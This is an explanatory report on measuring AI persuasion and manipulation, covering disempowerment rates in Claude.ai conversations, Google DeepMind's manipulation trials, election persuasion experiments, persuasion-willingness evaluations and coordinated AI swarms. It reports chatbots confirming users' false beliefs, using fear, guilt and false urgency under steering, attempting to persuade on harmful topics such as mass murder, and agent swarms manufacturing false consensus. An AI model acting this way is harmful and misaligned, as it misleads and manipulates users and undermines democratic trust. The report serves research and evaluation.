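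AI also tends to mirror users' biases, according to David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If a chatbot nudged left-wing users left and right-wing users right by the same amount, average opinion wouldn't move, but people would end up further apart.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Voting answers can be checked against official rules, but most conversations have no answer key. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a broader kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, or the person's value judgments or actions don't reflect his or her own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured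 the potential for this to happen, in three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is spying on him.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to the AI, such as whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote word for word.

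One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated each form as none, mild, moderate or severe in the remaining conversations, so researchers didn't have to read private chats.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two forms were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending an AI-written message and said "it wasn't me". They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These may be underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

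The model agreed with falsehoods the user already believed more often than it invented them, which was rare. Users commonly sought out that agreement and built on it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice might therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

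Rare events are difficult to count accurately. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. If, hypothetically, it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe. The study also doesn't show what would have happened without the AI. Friends and horoscopes confirm people's suspicions too, and some of these users would have found agreement elsewhere.

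### From one in ten thousand to millions

Suppose a billion people each have one chatbot conversation a week, and one in 10,000 of those conversations goes badly wrong. These numbers are invented, but that amount of use is modest for a popular chatbot.

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000 conversations a week, or about 5.2 million a year

Sharma and colleagues make a similar estimate. They found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations daily. This assumes that the rate from one week of Claude conversations holds for other chatbots.

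The 5.2 million bad conversations in a year could involve many people or relatively few. If each person had 20 of them, 260,000 people would be affected, probably with deeper problems. If each had only one, 5.2 million people would be affected, and most might forget the conversation by the next day. A developer could distinguish these cases by following the same users over time, but Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations because of privacy restrictions.

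### What can be counted and who can act

Deliberate campaigns are easier to recognise because the operators' requests can reveal their intent. If operators ask a model to hide signs that they are Russian, that request is some of the evidence of a campaign. Ordinary use leaves no such evidence, and a user who asks for agreement and gets it may be pleased with the response.

Ordinary use is easier to measure in one respect, because a developer can draw a random sample of it. The 0.048% figure has a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%, but this covers only sampling variation, not classifier errors. Nobody has a random sample of influence operations, so no one can say what share of them OpenAI's cases represent.

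A developer can respond to a campaign by banning its accounts and sharing what it learned with social media companies, which can remove the posts. These measures have limits even against campaigns. The Russian operators lost their access to ChatGPT, but the articles on their institute's website had not come from ChatGPT.

Banning accounts doesn't address harm from ordinary use, because the account holder is the person who got the bad answer. The product or its sources have to change instead. A developer can train the model to disagree more, or make it consult current official pages. De la Fuente and colleagues also want election offices to keep their pages up to date and readable by the software that gathers material for chatbots. One correction to a popular model can reach all of its users at once, whereas investigators have to find campaigns one by one.

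### Cases in between

Some harms are side effects of a goal that somebody chose. Sharma and colleagues found that, in Claude's user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which learns which answers people like and rewards the chatbot for giving them. The study also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A company that optimised for approval or time spent could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. These results concern ratings, not revenue or hours of use, and they may partly show that people like to defer. But if a company has such figures and keeps the same target, it is hard to call the harm unintended.

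Campaigners can also influence people through their ordinary use of chatbots. Some American political operatives told the news outlet NOTUS that they had begun trying to shape what chatbots say, with some success. A strategist can do this by publishing web pages for chatbots to find, which doesn't require an account that a developer could ban. Topics with few authoritative sources are especially vulnerable to this. A fake institute with a respectable website might serve the same purpose, though OpenAI didn't report that any chatbot had cited the Burke Institute. Deliberate campaigns and ordinary use can also combine to overload public bodies, as when a council receives some letters generated by a lobby and others from residents who each asked a chatbot for help.

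Swarup describes a harm that doesn't require anyone to use AI. Because realistic fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that opponents generated it with AI. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. The developer has no prompt to find or answer to correct, so evidence of the harm would have to come from how the public and the press respond to real recordings.

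## Measuring how far a model changes one person's mind

Controlled experiments can show whether a chatbot changed people's minds, at least among those who take part. Banned accounts and chat logs rarely show this.

### The standard experiment

Most of these studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. **Baseline.** Participants rate their view of a policy, a candidate or a product, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
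2. **Random assignment.** A computer assigns each participant to a persuasive chatbot or to a comparison group.
3. **Conversation.** Participants exchange several messages with a chatbot whose instructions tell it which side to argue for. The comparison group reads something or chats about an unrelated topic.
4. **Second measurement.** Participants rate their view again.
5. **Behavioural task.** Researchers offer a chance to act on the view, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a payment.
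6. **Debriefing.** Researchers explain the purpose of the study and what was made up.

The comparison group is essential because ratings change even without persuasion. Someone who gives an extreme answer at first will often give a milder one ten minutes later. Many studies leave out the behavioural task, even though moving a slider takes little effort and people may do it to please the researcher.

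### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Google DeepMind experiment on manipulation. It distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason freely, and it occurs even if the attempt to manipulate them fails. Outcome harm occurs only if manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. The researchers used propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy for outcome harm.

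Nine studies with 10,101 participants covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. About a third of participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro under explicit steering, meaning its instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. Another third talked with it under non-explicit steering, where it also had a hidden goal but its instructions didn't mention tactics and told it not to deceive. The rest turned over static information cards that favoured one side.

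In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether the US government should stop funding public broadcasters. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a real $1 bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements and could spend some of their bonus on a trial supply.

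The study reports its results as odds ratios. Among people who began on the opposite side in the finance task, 65% switched funds after talking with the explicitly steered model, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. The odds of switching were about 1.87 to 1 with the model and 0.54 to 1 with the cards, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The share of people who switched was about 1.9 times as high with the model, though the odds ratio is easily misread as meaning it was 3.4 times as high.

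The table below gives the odds ratios for explicit steering, then non-explicit steering, each compared with the cards. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. "Strengthened" means people who were neutral or already on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
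| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Beliefs changed more than behaviour did. In finance, 62% of people in the explicit group staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In public policy, 40% signed the petition, compared with 34%, but the difference in donations could easily have been due to chance.

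The weak results in health may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health. An odds ratio of 1 in this study means that the model did no better than one-sided cards, not that it had no effect. The odds ratios would probably have been higher if the comparison group had seen no persuasion.

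Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A developer that tested only in the UK and measured only beliefs would have missed this.

### Trying harder did not reliably work better

To measure how often the model used manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight of them, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups. Across all three domains, explicit steering did significantly better in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

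Conversations were less likely to change beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. Still, the overall result suggests that counting a model's tactics before release is a poor way to predict how much damage they would do.

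### Voters in the US, Canada and Poland

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiments on real elections. They randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one or the other of the two leading candidates, so that the study wouldn't shift opinion overall. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

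Cornell University's press release, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2025), reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 election, a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, although Czarnek gives this figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The Cornell release also reports that models moved opposition voters by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

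*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American effect was initially two to three points and that about a third of it remained a month later. The lasting effect was therefore a point or less, which is still notable for a conversation of a few minutes.

The press release describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional ads, but the figure for ads comes from tests during the 2016 and 2020 elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the two within one experiment. It randomly assigned 5,267 people to a chatbot, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or a placebo, and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the video. That experiment was about policies such as the minimum wage rather than candidates, so the results don't strictly conflict. But comparing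 chatbots and ads within one experiment is the better way to estimate uplift, because both groups come from the same population at the same time.

### Measuring willingness

Experiments on people can't cover the most harmful topics, since no ethics board would let a chatbot try to recruit study participants into a terrorist group. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring whether a model tries to persuade, rather than whether it succeeds. Their Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, built at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, counts as an attempt any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

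The test has 600 topics in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as mass murder. One model is told to persuade a second model, which plays a person who starts out disagreeing. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. On a sample that three researchers also labelled, this judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. It was poor at grading how strong an attempt was, so it is used only to decide whether there was one.

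In 2025, Kowal and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 plainly harmful topics but refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training had apparently covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a re-test a few months later, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all such requests, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. Gemini 3 Pro’s rate also depended on how much it reasoned before answering, from about 90% with little reasoning to about 25% with a lot. Developers have since replaced these models, but the swings between releases suggest that a good score for one model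 is weak evidence about its successor.

The evaluation tests only whether a model obeys an explicit instruction. A model that refuses every such instruction could still flatter users into bad decisions or slip a political slant into ordinary answers.

### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Simulated users are cheap, and a developer can expose them to anything. They also do well at some prediction tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real average effects at about 0.85 to 0.94.

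But predicting an average is easier than realistically playing a person in a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people in an online forum who had stated which replies changed their view. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. This flaw matters in a test for manipulation, which often works through emotion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that a naive persuader too easily moved an ordinary language model playing the target. Changing the simulator also changed which leading models ranked as most persuasive.

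Google DeepMind's study measured propensity with both simulated users and real people. With simulated users, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Both rates were more than twice those with real people, although explicit steering produced the higher rate in both groups. Simulated users therefore seem useful for finding problems and comparing versions of a model, but much less useful for estimating how many people would change their minds. Only trials with people can do that, and they are slow, expensive and restricted to mild topics.

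### From paid volunteers to ordinary life

Even a good trial measures participants who are paid for their attention. They can't leave when the chatbot brings up immigration, and no rival campaign interrupts the conversation. In the election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more guarded or more compliant, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

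The most direct evidence on how persuasion in experiments compares with persuasion in ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In a conventional survey experiment with 1,406 people, a single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about a third of the typical spread in people's answers. Eight weeks of subtle, covert persuasion during ordinary use of an AI assistant had only modest effects, possibly because people mostly use assistants for other things and persuasive conversations were rare. If so, the larger effect is real but applies to a situation that seldom arises unless someone can get people to talk politics with a chatbot.

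Attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share of people who actually signed by 19.7 percentage points. The instructions that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. For example, packing the conversation with information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

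The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments, but with only 15 conditions in one and 8 in the other, a moderate correlation could have been missed.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and researchers can't raise the stakes much without risking real harm. Google DeepMind used invented funds, supplements and charities, and participants could lose at most a small bonus. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) came closer to real life by letting 2,012 readers choose an actual e-book. When the AI was free to promote sponsored titles, 61.2% of readers chose one, well above the rates when the shop only placed those titles prominently. Even in that study, the worst outcome was getting an unwanted book. Researchers can still only guess how people would respond if their savings were at stake.

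### Telling manipulation from good argument

Changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself. Someone who reconsiders after learning a relevant fact has benefited, and the finance conversations in Google DeepMind's study may simply have helped people understand the funds. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts sound and manipulative influence together.

The election experiments have the same ambiguity. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims, and barring them from using facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. Most of the claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the philosopher Adina Roskies warned that apparent facts sway people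 "regardless of their accuracy". True claims can also mislead if the model leaves out facts that favor the other side.

Counting tactics doesn't resolve this, because people disagree about what counts as one. A warning about a real danger, for example, can use the same words as an appeal to fear. Google DeepMind's automated judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult ones, the judge agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance would predict, and laypeople agreed with experts no more often than chance.

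### What a developer can conclude before release

If a model changes people's minds much more than one-sided cards do, that shows it can persuade under favourable conditions, and a campaigner who can find an audience might achieve the same effect with it. A null result is weaker evidence that the model can't persuade, because someone else may write better instructions or train it further for persuasion. Vargiu and Nai report that such training can make a model up to 50% more effective.

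Small samples make null results even weaker evidence. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found no evidence that the model was more effective at manipulation than its predecessor. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of belief change had roughly doubled on average, though the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. They think the most likely explanation is that the model really was more persuasive. That conclusion is slightly too strong for such noisy data, but the data don't show that the two models were equally persuasive either. The later study with 10,101 participants doesn't resolve this because it compared Gemini 3 Pro with cards, not with the older model.

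Developers can act most directly on propensity. If a model agrees to argue for mass murder, they can retrain it and run the test again the same day. They can't convert an odds ratio into a number of changed votes or lost savings, or assume that a result from one country or subject holds in another. Google's exploratory capability level for manipulation concerns severe harm, and an experiment with a $1 bonus can provide only a little of the evidence needed to assess that risk.

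## Personalisation, targeting and volume as separate sources of influence

AI could increase a campaign's influence by writing more persuasive arguments than a human writer, adapting them to each reader, helping choose which readers to contact, or producing far more material. People call all of this "AI persuasion", but the remedies differ. Restricting access to personal data, for example, would do little about a model that persuades people by giving them a lot of facts.

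| Source of influence | Meaning | What an experiment should vary |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness per message | How far one message or conversation moves the average person who receives it | The model or its instructions, with one contact per person |
| Personalisation | Adapting a message to what the sender knows about one person | Whether the model gets that person's data, with the same model and task |
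| Microtargeting | Choosing which people receive which message, from data about them | The rule for assigning messages, with a fixed stock of messages |
| Volume | How many messages or conversations people receive in total | The number of contacts, with the same kind of message |

Many researchers also call personalisation "microtargeting", but microtargeting doesn't require any new writing. A campaign with one leaflet about taxes and another about hospitals can send each to the voters most likely to respond to it. The benefit of microtargeting seems to depend on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a 2023 experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which even randomly chosen messages moved opinion on a universal basic income, but only microtargeted messages clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

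### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The experiments followed the standard design and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied each model's size, training, instructions and access to personal data to estimate how much each affected persuasion.

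| Change | Extra shift in attitudes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks the replies, companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
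| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Larger models persuaded people more when the researchers had trained them all for conversation in the same way. Among companies' finished models, size had no clear effect, probably because each company trains its models differently. The two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

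The reward model was a second model trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore get a strongly persuasive chatbot without using a large company's model or facing its safeguards.

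Personalisation mattered much less. In the simplest version, the model saw the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the more elaborate versions, the researchers also used nine facts such as age and party affiliation to train the model or to choose its replies. No method produced a gain of more than one point.

### Facts, true and false

The most effective of eight sets of instructions to the model was to provide a lot of information. This worked better than storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. Moral appeals did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of attitude change, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

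This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides stronger evidence. In its experiments, AI models beat elite debaters while writing 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. This still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, since the replies were also shorter and slower.

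More persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to focus on information. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Training on persuasive conversations made the open models more accurate, with no significant change in persuasion.

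These results don't rule out a model that is both persuasive and truthful, but listeners may not favour it over a less truthful one. In the experiments with debaters, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

### Why some studies found more from personalisation

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported a much larger effect. They had 900 people argue an assigned side in short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than those who debated a person without them.

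That figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating an AI. GPT-4 without personal data had 22% higher odds than a human opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the odds for GPT-4 with personal data by the odds without it gives a gain from personalisation of about 49%. This gain, based on two groups of 150 debates each, was only just statistically significant. The personalised GPT-4 also had an instruction to use the data astutely to persuade, which might itself have made it more persuasive.

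Earlier studies used written messages instead of debates. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence across 1,788 participants when they were matched to people's psychological profiles than when they were generic. Some of the study's measures were behavioural intentions, such as willingness to pay, but others were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also used such ratings in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which matched political ads to people's openness to experience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* warns that these ratings rarely correlate with real changes of mind.

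Richer data doesn't explain why the results differ. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their views, which seem more useful than six demographic facts, but the effect was still small.

The length of the exchange is a more promising explanation. In a long conversation, people reveal information about themselves that even a model given no personal data can use, so the "generic" group gets some personalisation too. A model that makes 25 claims is also likely to make one that the listener finds convincing. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

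If this is right, personalisation should help most with short messages, but the evidence is mixed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recount that political messages adapted to people's demographics were no more persuasive than generic ones. They had tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find an advantage for personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalised with the wrong details did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a campaign with poor data could lose support by personalising.

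### Memory and familiarity

Most of these experiments involve a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who talks to the same assistant or AI companion every day might trust it more, and it could remember which arguments had worked. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for such a persuader, which records each persona's past sessions, current trust and receptiveness, concessions, and responses to different strategies. This shows that researchers are working on the idea, but a design built around personas isn't evidence of how real people would respond.

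*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's memory on 992 people who asked it for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had the user's answers to a survey, and a third knew nothing about the user. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and neither kind of personalisation significantly changed this. At first, both personalised versions made people less inclined to take the advice, perhaps because it seems intrusive when an unfamiliar chatbot already knows things about you.

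Memory had some smaller effects. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them, which would give a persuader more information to use. They also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a task at the end, although these results were exploratory. Since everyone had five sessions, the trial can't fully separate the effect of repeated contact from that of getting used to the study. The chatbot also wasn't trying to change anyone's views.

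A chatbot's manner may influence users separately from its memory. Akbulut and colleagues report that Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and found some effects on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to past conversations made people see it more as a friend than a tool, but didn't affect their social or emotional health.

The field experiment on stealth persuasion comes closest to testing familiarity and persuasion together. All 3,160 participants used the same chatbot for four weeks. A randomly chosen group then got a version that covertly argued against their views on a basic income, while the rest kept the ordinary one. After eight weeks, the covert version had moved the group's attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. People who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved somewhat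 more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A few weeks of paid use is still very different from confiding in a companion chatbot for a year.

### Cheap messages and scarce attention

AI greatly reduces the cost of writing a message, but a campaign also has to get someone to read it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* puts the computing cost of one persuasive conversation at about $0.05. When the researchers recruited people through social media ads that offered no payment, advertising raised the total to $3.68, so free computing would have saved little more than 1%. Offering people $1 to talk reduced the total to $2.64, but of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

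*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the effect per person and too little on how many people are exposed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* says that exposure also varies far more than persuasiveness from one piece of digital content to another. Both points support the view that reach is often the main limit on influence.

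Repeating a message to the same people is less promising than reaching new people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first message moves someone by one point and each later message moves them half as much as the one before. Even an unlimited number of messages would then move that person by only two points, the same total change as sending one message to each of two people.

Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment that repeatedly exposed 845 people to messages about climate change. People who already favoured scientific authority became more likely to support action, while those biased against it found the messages exhausting and became less likely to support it. In the stealth experiment, some people got a covertly persuasive chatbot. The third of them whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many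 persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. However, even they averaged fewer than two such conversations, so this is little evidence of what dozens would do.

One good reason to think repetition matters is that persuasion fades. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Repeating a campaign every month might preserve more of the effect, but the researchers left that question for future work.

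### Coordinated swarms

High volume could also work by making a view look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied styles, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated themselves, which made them easier to detect. One person could run thousands of AI personas, which could test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best.

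The main argument is that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If a thousand accounts in different online communities appear to belong to independent neighbours and all doubt an election result, a reader may take this as evidence against the result, even though one operator controls them all. No single post has to be persuasive, so an experiment that measures the effect of one message would miss this mechanism almost entirely.

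Schroeder and colleagues support parts of this with documented cases. AI-generated fakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024, and a pro-Kremlin network copied articles across hundreds of websites apparently intended for the software that collects AI training data. But the paper is a policy argument and doesn't include an experiment with a swarm, so its claims that swarms will escape detection, manufacture a false consensus and erode trust in courts or election officials are predictions. Schroeder and colleagues describe the routes to democratic harm as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms recommend posts, sell ads and moderate content.

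Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They emphasise that human operators were slow and expensive, which AI could change. But the concentrated audience suggests that the campaign also struggled to get attention, and more posts might only have reached the same 1% more often. AI swarms would be more dangerous if they could join new communities and win real followers there. Most of the campaigns that OpenAI has reported failed to do this, but they mostly involved people prompting a chatbot by hand, so they are weak evidence about swarms.

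### What each variable requires of a test

Before release, a developer can measure persuasiveness per message with an ordinary trial. The trial should use the strongest instructions available and a reward model to choose the replies, because a determined campaigner might use both. For an open model, the trial should also include further training for persuasion.

Testing personalisation requires a comparison group that talks to the same model without the model having their personal data. Another group, whose model receives someone else's data, would show what happens when the data is wrong. Testing the effect of memory takes weeks or months, and a developer may not want to delay a release that long, so some of the testing may have to continue after release. The effect of microtargeting depends on a campaign's data about its audience and on how differently people respond to the same messages.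 A developer could test whether a model assigns messages better than a simple rule does, but the result would apply only to the audience and issue tested.

Volume depends mostly on how a model is deployed. A developer can see how much text an account generates but often not who reads it, while a social media platform can count readers but may not know which model wrote the posts. Schroeder and colleagues want AI companies to put their models through standard persuasion tests, and they want platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated accounts. Both are necessary because a new model might be no more persuasive than the last one in a trial but still make a swarm of accounts much cheaper to run, for instance by keeping a thousand invented characters consistent without supervision.

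## From a small effect per person to a political result

A trial can show that a chatbot moves the average person by three points. The effect on an election also depends on how many people use the chatbot, whether they stay persuaded until they vote, and what the other side does in the meantime. The simplest estimate multiplies these terms together:

votes switched = voters × reach × immediate effect × share that persists × (1 − share cancelled)

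The immediate effect is the share of people reached who switch from one candidate to the other. The share cancelled is the share of this effect that the opposing side undoes. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one.

Suppose there are 10 million voters, and a campaign reaches 5% of them with a chatbot that has a three-point effect (these numbers are invented for illustration). That is 500,000 people, of whom 15,000 change their minds. If 40% of the change persists until election day and the other side does nothing, 6,000 votes switch and the margin moves by 12,000 votes, or 0.12 points. If the campaign reaches 60% of voters instead, 72,000 votes switch and the margin moves by 1.44 points.

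The number of voters is the only term we know well. Trials measure the immediate effect fairly precisely, but under artificial conditions and often on the wrong scale. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will probably still vote for the opponent, so a three-point shift in ratings needn't mean that 3% of people switch. A few follow-up studies measure persistence. Surveys measure reach, but the results vary greatly with the question asked, and estimates of the share cancelled are mostly guesses.

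### How many voters AI reaches

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late September 2026, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

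Three weeks later, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. This is much lower than the AP-NORC figure, probably because AP-NORC asked about AI in general and included people who only planned to use it. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) adds that 40% of these users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

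Many more people see AI-written text without choosing to use a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see AI summaries in their search results at least sometimes. Most searches have nothing to do with politics, but Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had already received election details through an AI search summary.

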